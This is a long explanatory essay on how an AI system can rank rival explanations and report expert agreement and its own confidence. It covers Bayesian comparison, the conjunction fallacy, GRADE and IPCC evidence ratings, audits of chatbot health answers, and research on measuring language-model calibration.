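In his example, a detective finds a woman shot dead in her home. Her brother reported the death, and there is no suicide note. The detective thinks of three explanations: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The missing note counts against suicide because it would be less surprising if the brother had shot her. Hired killings are very rare, so that explanation starts out much less likely than the brother shooting her himself. The detective can therefore judge that the brother shooting her is the most likely of the three explanations without using percentages.

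Dellsén compares this to finding the tallest person in a room by having everyone line up in order of height. Nobody needs a tape measure. The mathematics works in the same way, because the total at the bottom of Bayes' rule is the same for every explanation and cancels out when we compare two of them:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) × P(H₁)] / [P(E | H₂) × P(H₂)]

To get a percentage, though, the detective needs that total, which includes explanations the detective has never thought of. At the lake, raising the likelihoods for unlisted causes cut the probability of the crash from 90% to 77%, but the crash was still about 11 times as probable as the spill, because that comparison didn't depend on the unlisted causes.

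Sometimes it is hard even to rank the explanations. Suicide is more common than assassination, but assassination would explain the missing note. Dellsén thinks the note's absence might settle that comparison, but accepts that this method gives no clear ranking in closer cases.

Dellsén allows one exception. If we have good reason to think that every alternative, including those nobody has considered, would explain the evidence very badly, the remaining explanation must be close to certain. He puts the atomic theory of matter and Darwin's theory of natural selection in this group. Stanford, who worries about unconceived alternatives, would object. Dellsén is right that such cases exist, but the good reason has to come from a long record of testing, which explanations of a week-old fish kill don't have.

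Percentages can also come from sources other than explanatory quality, such as records of past cases. If a fisheries agency had investigated 200 summer fish kills and traced 120 of them to low oxygen, those records would be a reasonable basis for a prior. Without such records, a system may be able to say only that the crash is a better explanation than the spill. That is enough to choose a working hypothesis, although Dellsén notes that it can make sense to start with a less probable explanation if it is much easier to test.

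### Why good stories mislead

Suppose the system now tells the resident that the factory's managers knew for years that its waste was feeding the algae, did nothing, and left the fish to suffocate when the heat set off a bloom. This is a more satisfying answer than "the oxygen ran out". It is also much less likely to be true, because every part of it has to be true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

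There is a 90% chance that the crash happened. If there is a 50% chance that the factory's waste fed the bloom, the chance that both claims are true is 45%. If there is then a 30% chance that the managers knew, the chance that the whole story is true is 13.5%.

People often judge a detailed story more probable than one part of it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most of them rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as a more likely description of her than "bank teller".

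One reason for the mistake may be that details can raise an explanation's likelihood even as they lower its probability. Take the claim that someone secretly emptied a tank of poison into the lake that night, strong enough to kill every species by morning. The claim already includes the overnight deaths, so its likelihood is 1, compared with 0.6 for spills in general. But if only one spill in twenty is like that, its prior is 0.01. After the news of the overnight deaths, its probability is about 2%, while that of a spill of any kind is 26%.

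Van Fraassen made this a general objection, arguing that a better explanation has to say more and that a theory that says more can't be more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) answers that this is obvious only when one theory extends the other. Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, and it is hard to see how relativity has more ways of being false. So the objection applies when comparing a spill with the same spill plus villains, but it doesn't show that explaining more makes the crash less probable than the spill.

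Explaining something can also make people believe it. In experiments, people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate how likely it was. The psychologist Derek Koehler surveyed some of these studies in 1991. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people sometimes grossly overrated simple explanations compared with complicated ones.

In experiments by Douven, however, participants who gave more weight to explanation when they updated their beliefs tended to be more accurate, so paying attention to explanation is not always a mistake. The danger is in treating the experience of having explained something as evidence for the explanation.

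Koehler's survey covered how people judge whether events will happen, so it doesn't directly show what a language model does when someone asks why the fish died. Still, a model may well go wrong in a similar way if it writes three fluent paragraphs on how the factory killed the fish and then estimates the probability with those paragraphs in its context. It would be safer to set the priors and likelihoods first. If the model has to write the explanations first, it should write one of similar length for each rival.

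### Do language models prefer simple explanations?

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler explanations are better. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether language models apply this principle, and a later version covers seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3.

The puzzles use invented categories so that models can't rely on prior knowledge. In one of them, rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy. A model could instead propose that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, but that takes three claims to cover the same facts.

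Sun and Saparov counted how often a model's answer explained every observation and how often it matched the simplest answer exactly. They also gave each answer a quality score:

quality = (average uses per claim in the model's answer) / (average uses per claim in the simplest answer)

A "use" is one appearance of a claim in the proof of an observation. In the worked example, the simplest answer has three claims with three uses each. A padded answer has five claims with ten uses in total, an average of two per claim, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero. When three people with graduate science degrees chose the best of three answers to each of 100 puzzles, the score agreed with the majority 79% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

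On the easiest puzzles, which had one missing claim and a single level of categories, every model scored above 80%, even when only the simplest answer counted. Puzzles with several missing claims were much harder. Adding a second level of categories lowered accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing claims rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but very rarely in the simplest way.

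GPT-5.4 and o3 consistently beat the older Llama3-70B. On puzzles with few levels, often close to 100% of answers explained everything, but noticeably fewer gave the simplest explanation. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. Common errors included adding unnecessary claims, repeating an observation as if it explained itself, and reversing a relationship, as in "all mammals are cats".

These results show how well models find simple explanations, which is different from finding probable ones. If all dalpists are rainy, then rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and so is Jerry. The simple answer therefore implies the three-part answer and claims more, so it can't be more probable. The two are rivals only if the three-part answer adds that no general rule explains the pattern. Sun and Saparov justify their score by assuming that theories with fewer basic claims have higher priors. That assumption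 is reasonable for a puzzle, but applying it to a lake needs a separate argument.

Suppose trout, perch and carp all die in a lake on the same night, and a model attributes the trout deaths to heat, the perch deaths to disease and the carp deaths to a spill. If each cause has a 1% chance of occurring on a given night, independently of the others, the chance of all three occurring that night is one in a million. A single cause that kills all three species would be 100 times as probable, even if it occurred on only one night in 10,000.

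## Finding out how far experts agree

The priors and likelihoods for the lake were hypothetical. A real system would have to get such numbers from people who have studied fish kills, so it would need to know how far those people agree.

Agreement among experts is evidence because they could have disagreed. Suppose five biologists separately investigate whether the lake ran out of oxygen. Each has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, their mistakes are independent, and yes and no were equally likely at the start. If all five say yes, the odds that they are right are (0.7 / 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. But if one biologist investigated and the other four just repeated the conclusion, the probability is only 70%.

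### Why the amount of text is a poor guide

Much of what people write about a subject repeats what someone else wrote. If a resident posts that a factory poisoned a lake and 200 people share the post, the copies add no evidence, because people would have shared it whether or not it was true. But a language model learns by predicting text, so a claim that appears 201 times in its training data may look well established.

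McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, argues that the amount of text about a health question depends on how popular the question is. News stories cover breakthroughs more than corrections and retractions. This does little harm with a claim like "smoking causes lung cancer", which researchers have confirmed and repeated for decades. McNeil expects more trouble with everyday questions that have been studied much less, such as whether to cut out seed oils.

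Counting only scientific papers would not solve the problem. The Stanford professor interviewed in IAI TV's *John Ioannidis* says biomedicine produces about three million papers a year, most of them "probably subpar", and cites an estimate that 5.8% of those from 2023 were entirely fake. That would be about 170,000 fake papers in one year. The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) describes a hoax disease whose inventor left absurd clues, including a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, the starship from *Star Trek*. Chatbots treated the disease as real, and it even appeared in the scientific literature.

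A system that can search the web can look for people who have already read the studies and judged them, so it doesn't have to count the studies itself.

### Which sources to check first

The best place to start is an assessment body, a panel that reviews the state of a whole field. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known example. Its authors weigh the evidence together and publish both their conclusions and their reasons.

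Systematic reviews come next. Reviewers gather all the studies they can find on one question, judge the quality of each and combine the results. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes many of the most trusted ones in medicine. A review usually covers a narrower question than an assessment does.

Surveys of experts measure agreement directly, but they reveal little about the reasons for it. Their results also depend heavily on who replies. Most respondents to a survey of "biologists" about the lake might never have studied fish.

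A single study ranks lower because its result may be a fluke or depend on unusual conditions. McNeil complains that chatbots often find one study that matches the question and present it as established science. Commentary, which includes news stories, blog posts and remarks by individual experts, ranks last. It is still useful for finding studies and objections that a system might otherwise miss.

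This order ranks sources by how well they describe the state of a field, and sometimes a lower-ranked source is right. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, recall that doctors widely prescribed drugs for irregular heartbeat because they believed the drugs would reduce deaths from heart attacks. Then a single placebo-controlled trial, which was better evidence than the doctors' shared belief, found that the drugs increased deaths.

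No international panel will have assessed the resident's lake. The system may find that freshwater biologists agree that algal blooms can suffocate fish, but find only one local report on whether a bloom did so here. Agreement on the general mechanism doesn't imply agreement on the particular case, so the system should treat the two questions separately.

### How GRADE rates medical evidence

GRADE is a method for rating the certainty of a body of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. More than 100 organisations use it, including the World Health Organization and Cochrane. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains how reviewers choose a rating.

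The starting level depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from other studies usually starts at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't. Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating:

| Reason to lower | What it means |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The studies had flaws, such as patients knowing which treatment they got |
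| Inconsistency | The studies got very different results and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question |
| Imprecision | There is too little data to pin down the effect |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results probably never appeared |

Each reason usually lowers the rating by one level, or two if the problem is very serious. Reviewers can also raise the rating, mostly for non-randomised studies, when the effect is large, when a bigger dose has a bigger effect, or when any remaining bias would have hidden the effect rather than created it. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer would start at low. But the effect is very large and grows with the number of cigarettes, so the rating can rise.

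Reviewers rate each outcome separately. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a review of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights:

| Outcome | Without stockings | With stockings | Reason to lower | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots without symptoms, low-risk travellers | 10 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | None | High |
| Clots in veins near the skin | 13 per 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 | The data also fit a small increase | Moderate |
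| Swelling, on a 10-point scale | 6 to 9 | 4.7 points lower | Unproven measure, and assessors not blinded | Low |

The question "Do flight stockings work?" therefore has three answers, each with a different level of certainty, though all three come from the same set of trials. GRADE also has standard wording for each level. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists "reduces" for high certainty, "probably reduces" for moderate, "may reduce" for low and "very uncertain" for very low.

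Evidence can be strong even without a comparison group. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Of these, 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. That counts as high-certainty evidence because bowels almost never perforate on their own in such a short time. By contrast, fish often die in hot weather with no factory nearby, so fish deaths near a factory are much weaker evidence that the factory caused them.

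The ratings still depend on judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding that rated a trial at high risk of bias if it had one serious flaw, while a review of antipsychotic drugs and fractures required at least three. A system should therefore read the reasons for a rating as well as the rating.

### How much of medicine is well established?

Howick and colleagues took a random sample of 2,428 Cochrane reviews from 2008 to March 2021. In these, they found 1,567 interventions that reviewers had compared with a placebo, usual care or no treatment and rated with GRADE.

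Only 158 of the interventions, or 10.1%, had high-certainty evidence on the first main outcome listed. Another 31 had it on a different main outcome. The highest rating on any outcome was moderate for 30.1% of all the interventions, low for 34.0% and very low for 23.8%. Just 87 interventions, or 5.6%, had high-certainty evidence of a statistically significant benefit and were also judged by the reviewers to work.

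A system that describes every treatment in the same confident tone will often sound more certain than the evidence allows. But the title of the paper is easy to misread, because weak evidence that a treatment works is not evidence that it doesn't. The sample left out 684 interventions that reviewers had compared only with another active treatment. McNeil goes too far in applying these figures to "the other 90% of health knowledge". They cover treatments in Cochrane reviews, and health knowledge also includes much that is settled about anatomy, physiology and the causes of disease. Moderate certainty, the highest rating that nearly a third of the sample received, is enough to justify "probably".

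### The IPCC's matrix of evidence and agreement

GRADE rates the evidence, and the IPCC's scheme also rates how far experts agree. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work give consistent results. The two ratings form a nine-square grid, and confidence rises towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement.

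The corners of the grid call for different treatment. The examples here come from outside the guidance:

| Evidence | Agreement | What authors report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | High | A level of confidence or a probability | Smoking as a cause of lung cancer |
| Limited | High | Confidence if possible, otherwise both ratings | Old advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs |
| Robust | Low | Confidence if possible, otherwise both ratings | The main cause of the 2008 financial crisis |
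| Limited | Low | Both ratings only | The lake on the morning after the fish died |

The advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs shows why it helps to ask separately whether experts agree and what evidence they have. According to Howick and colleagues, experts recommended this position because they thought babies would be less likely to choke on vomit. Large studies later found that it increased the risk of sudden infant death. A system that checked only for agreement would have passed on the advice with confidence. Checking the evidence as well would have shown that the advice was based mostly on an idea about choking.

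Authors can then choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that these levels are not probabilities, which the IPCC expresses with a separate set of likelihood words. No fixed rule converts a position on the grid into a level, so authors have to give a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence and agreement. That account is probably the most useful part for an AI system, because it shows which studies a conclusion depends on. The IPCC was still using both scales when *Uncertainty*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on its methods, came out in 2022.

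### What happened when researchers tested chatbots

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested how chatbots handle health topics that attract misinformation, and published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek the same 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, they counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

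Two experts rated the answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, for a total of 49.6%. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) reports that 32% of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions.

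The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about a quarter of answers were problematic. They did worst on nutrition and athletic performance, and also did poorly on stem cells. McNeil puts the share of problematic answers across those three topics at about two thirds. Yet BMJ Group reports that the answers consistently sounded certain and had few caveats, so readers could not tell from the tone that answers on some topics were much less reliable.

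Only two of the 250 answers were refusals, both from Meta AI. McNeil treats this as a sign of overconfidence, but it is weak evidence because, as he notes, every question had a clear evidence-based answer. A good chatbot would usually have corrected the misleading question instead of refusing it.

The researchers wrote the prompts to push chatbots towards bad advice, which probably raised the error rate. They also used free versions of models that are now nearly two years old. There were only ten questions on each topic, so the wording of the questions could explain some of the gap between topics. Nobody asked doctors the same questions. Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, objects that people judge AI health advice by a standard they have never used for the healthcare system. That is a fair objection to judging AI by the finding that half the answers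 were problematic, but it doesn't excuse chatbots for sounding equally sure about everything.

McNeil doubts that today's models would change the core finding, but he argues this without a new test. Newer tests have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, and no answer was potentially harmful. This result doesn't refute McNeil, because there is much less folklore about a wrist injury than about nutrition.

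Some newer models still have problems with references. In the *BMJ Open* audit, none of the chatbots' 25 attempts at a list of scientific references was fully accurate. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that the share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A system needs to open a review before citing it as proof that experts agree.

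### False balance and false consensus

False balance makes a settled question look open. A chatbot does this if it gives equal weight to the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism and to claims that they do. The raters in the *BMJ Open* audit looked specifically for this fault. Mastrandrea and colleagues let IPCC authors state a finding without a qualifier when evidence and understanding are overwhelming.

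The opposite error is false consensus, which hides a serious minority. If a survey finds that 80% of specialists favour one explanation and 20% favour another, saying "experts favour the first" leaves out one in five.

Groups of experts can create a false consensus. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that each author write down a personal assessment before the discussion starts. Running one AI model five times is a poor substitute for asking five experts separately, because every run relies on the same training and is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

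To tell a serious minority from a fringe, a system can check whether the dissenters work on the question, whether they have evidence of their own, and how the best reviews treat their objection. There is little reason to call the question open if reviewers have answered the objection in detail and the dissenters only repeat it. But the system should mention an objection that reviewers list as unresolved, even when most experts disagree with the dissenters.

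An AI system also needs to identify exactly which claim experts dispute. Climate scientists agree that humans have caused most of the recent warming, but they are less sure how much changes in clouds will add to future warming. An answer that expressed the same confidence in both claims would understate agreement on the first or overstate it on the second.

### When a system can disagree with an official body

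Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with a government agency or an official scientific body, and it wants Claude to contradict experts when there is good reason to. But it also points out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

The constitution's passages on honesty don't spell out what counts as a good reason. New evidence is the clearest example. Official assessments take years, and the IPCC published the main scientific volume of its last one in 2021. Governments have not agreed on a proposal to publish the next three main reports in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. A strong study from 2025 could change a particular finding long before the IPCC assesses it.

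Political pressure can be another reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* reports that some government delegations at an IPCC meeting pushed for edits that weakened or removed scientific language the panel had previously accepted. The Union is an advocacy group, so a system shouldn't take its account as neutral. But if an official summary seems oddly weak, the system can check it against the scientific chapters it summarizes.

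Sometimes an official body only seems to disagree with other experts, because it was answering a different question. A health agency may advise pregnant women to avoid a food because avoiding it is easy, even though there is little evidence of harm. An AI system can repeat that advice and still say that there is little evidence.

An argument that the system has thought of and finds convincing is a much worse reason to doubt the official view. Specialists on a panel have probably heard the argument before, so the system should look for their reply first. Even a good reason may justify only lower confidence in that view. Suppose an environment agency concludes that fish suffocated after an algal bloom, and a laboratory later finds pesticide in some of the fish, which someone had kept in a freezer. The system can tell a resident who asks that the agency reached its conclusion without that test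 result and that a spill is now more likely than before. It would need to know how much pesticide the fish contained before saying that the agency was wrong.

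## Measuring how confident the model itself is

To weigh the explanations for the dead fish, a system needed figures such as the chance of low oxygen at dawn after a chemical spill. It should look for these in research, but a language model will often have to supply them from what it learned in training. The model will produce a number whether it has a stable estimate or is guessing, so the system needs a way to tell the two apart.

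Researchers estimate a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes, from how much its repeated answers to the same question agree, or from its hidden states, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can also ask the model how sure it is, which is easier but often less informative.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. To score an answer, a system feeds in the question and the answer and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

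P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

This works best when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are usually well calibrated in that setting.

Explanations are longer, and length alone lowers the score. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of ten tokens scores 35% and one of forty tokens scores 1.5%. Many researchers therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which corresponds to 90% for both answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but admit that it has little theoretical justification. Even with the correction, the model's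 probability is split between "the fish suffocated" and "the lake ran out of oxygen", although they give the same explanation.

The score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the prompt. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers changed too, and AUROC, which measures how well the score separates correct from incorrect answers, rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of that change came from the wording of the instruction. A system should therefore measure token probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer, and shouldn't reuse a cut-off set under a different prompt.

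### Agreement among repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the model gives the same answer. The model picks each token partly at random, so its answers can vary. Farquhar's team group the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. They then calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

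SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here c is a group, and p(c) is its share of the probability. If token probabilities aren't available, the system can use the share of answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Suppose a system asks a model ten times what killed the fish:

| Explanation | Answers | Share, p | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen crash | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
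| Chemical spill | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Disease | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The last column adds up to 0.90. The total can range from 0, if all ten answers have the same meaning, to 2.30, if all ten have different meanings. Counting each wording as a separate answer could have given 2.30 even if the model had blamed the oxygen crash every time.

Farquhar's team tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models, including LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now old.

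Grouping can go wrong when answers differ only in how specific they are. In one example, the model gave the launch of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, and the method counted this as uncertainty. Explanations will often cause this problem. "Low oxygen after an algal bloom" implies "low oxygen", but the reverse isn't true, so a strict test would put them in different groups. Before it counts the groups, the system needs to set how specific an answer has to be.

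The share of answers in the largest group can also serve as a confidence level, here 60%. Nakkiran's team checked how well such shares are calibrated in more than 650 tests, with 50 answers per question. Base models were remarkably well calibrated when they answered directly. The proposed reason is that if a base model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, so training tends to close the gap. This works only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer.

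Further training with rewards or human preferences often worsened this calibration, usually by making models overconfident. In one family of models, the base version and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than one trained on preferences. Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration on mathematics, because the model couldn't predict its answer in advance. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it less often than that accuracy warranted. Most people use models that have had further training, so a system shouldn't treat "six out of ten" as 60% without checking it against questions with known answers.

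### Probes of hidden states

A probe is a small program that learns to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one that works before the model has written anything. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, then sorted the questions by whether the model went on to answer correctly. The line from the average "wrong" state to the average "right" state gave them a direction, w. They score a new question by how far its state, h, lies along that line:

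score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The result is a score, which further calibration could convert into a probability.

The team tested six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. A probe trained only on trivia also worked on questions about cities, famous people's birth years and Olympic medals, where it did better than the models' stated confidence. As few as 160 examples were enough for robust results. But on school mathematics problems, the probe did little better than chance.

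*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can also do well across questions just by recognising which ones are hard. Once the researcher took difficulty into account, hidden states read early in the reasoning added little when comparing different questions, but they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. For the lake, a low score might mean only that unexplained fish deaths are hard to diagnose, which was already known. Comparing the scores for the crash and the spill would be more informative.

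A probe also needs access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong. Contested explanations can rarely be marked this way, so the probe would have to learn from easier questions. The failure on mathematics suggests that it might not transfer from those to contested explanations.

### Asking the model for a number

A model's own statement of how sure it is may carry very little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while probes scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same questions.

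Kim and Kang supplied the answers and asked the models only for the probability that each was correct. Stated confidence rose by 11 points when they used the standard form of a correct answer instead of another accepted form, but by less than 6 when they used a correct answer instead of a plausible wrong one. The models also rated their own wrong answers about 4 points higher than another model's wrong answers to the same questions, although Kim and Kang never told them which model had written each answer. So a system that asks a model how likely it is that "toxic effluent" killed the fish may get a different number from one that asks about "a chemical spill".

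Researchers disagree about where these numbers come from. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* that Gemma 3 27B had already stored a confidence signal by the line break just after its answer. When they replaced the signal after a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. The signal also contained information about stated confidence that token probabilities didn't.

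Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue instead that a model has no such signal and must explore other possible answers before stating its confidence. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B 270 factual and mathematical questions. When it answered immediately, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Between 100 and 500 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.80, and longer reasoning raised it further. On factual questions, the extra reasoning made the stated confidence more informative without making the answers more accurate. A separate model that saw only the reasoning gave about equally reliable confidence estimates.

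These results show that exploring alternatives helps, but they don't rule out that the model has some information about its confidence before it reasons. Even without reasoning, its stated confidence scored 0.66 on the factual questions. The test also covered only one model, DeepSeek. The two studies could both be explained by a weak stored signal of confidence that improves with reasoning.

More reasoning doesn't always help, though. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models statements from IPCC reports and asked them to guess whether the IPCC had assigned each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. This task is closer to judging contested explanations than answering trivia is, but it tests whether a model can guess how sure experts are, not whether it can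 tell when its own answers are wrong.

Using the extra tokens to list other possible answers can expose the model's doubt, while using them to build a longer case for one answer may hide it. This is another reason to give each rival explanation equal space.

### Do models act on their confidence?

If these readings were only a by-product of the measurements, they would be unrelated to what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are related by letting models decline to answer, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

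They gave GPT-4o 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence from calibrated token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted when it would do so far better than the difficulty of the question did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. (The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", so other wording could produce a different figure.)

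To test for cause and effect, the team altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. Pushing them towards low confidence led the model to abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing them towards high confidence cut this to 7.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so raising its confidence didn't make it more knowledgeable.

Stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict abstention in all four models in the main analysis, even after controlling for the other. A system with access to both therefore has a reason to use both, although stated confidence was worse at identifying correct answers.

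The models didn't follow instructions about confidence exactly. When told to answer only above a set level of confidence, GPT-4o was too cautious. With a measured confidence of 80%, it abstained half the time when the required level was about 46%. A system that needs a firm cut-off should measure the model's confidence and apply the cut-off itself, rather than ask the model to apply it.

### Rating each rival separately

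Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, developed a method that suits rival explanations especially well. It starts from a weakness they call suggestibility, which is a model's tendency to accept whatever claim the prompt contains when it has little information about the subject. For instance, a model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, even though at most one can be true.

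The method uses this inconsistency to correct the model's confidence ratings. The model first gives an answer and several alternatives, called distractors. The system then asks the model to rate its confidence in each one in a separate prompt, and divides the main answer's rating by the sum of the ratings.

Suppose a model rates three explanations that exclude one another at 80%, 60% and 40%. The total is 180%, so the system divides each rating by 1.8:

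| Explanation | Rating on its own | After dividing | Share of ten answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen crash | 80% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Chemical spill | 60% | 33% | 30% | 32% |
| Disease | 40% | 22% | 10% | 16% |

The fourth column comes from the ten sampled answers above. The full method averages it with the divided ratings, because a model's answers and its judgements of those answers often disagree. In one test, Qwen3-8B's most likely answer was also its highest-rated one on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

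The model has to rate each explanation in a separate prompt. If it sees all three at once, it can make the ratings add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency. That inconsistency is useful because the total tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. A total of 180% is a stronger sign that the model is guessing than any one of its ratings.

The system also has to deal with overlapping explanations. If the list contained both "a toxic leak" and "a chemical discharge", each at 60%, the total would rise to 240% and the oxygen crash would fall to 33%. To prevent this, a second, smaller model estimates how far one claim implies or contradicts another. The total is then:

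total = f(main) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × k(c)

Here f is the model's rating, and the sum runs over the alternatives. The weight u shrinks when other alternatives imply the same thing, so two versions of the spill each count half and the total stays at 180%. The weight k is close to zero when an alternative doesn't contradict the main answer, so "The factory's waste fed the algae" would barely lower the divided rating for the oxygen crash. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, removing these weights raised the calibration error of the divided ratings from 0.171 to 0.358.

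If the ratings total less than 100%, as with 40%, 20% and 10%, the system leaves them unchanged because the right answer may be missing from the list. But when they total more than 100%, dividing by the total leaves nothing for the catch-all. To keep 10% for unlisted causes, the system could instead scale the ratings to add up to 90%. Ratings of 80%, 60% and 40%, for example, would become 40%, 30% and 20%. The published method doesn't include this adjustment, but it is necessary for contested explanations.

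The method improved calibration substantially. On hard factual questions, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.547 when the researchers asked it whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Measuring agreement among repeated answers lowered the error to 0.220, and the full method lowered it to 0.089. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, ten calls to the model gave better results than 100 repeated answers.

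The gains were less clear without access to token probabilities. GPT-4.1's calibration error was then 0.161, but its AUROC was only 0.605, compared with 0.750 for repeated answers. A system that has only the model's text should probably use repeated answers to decide which claims to trust.

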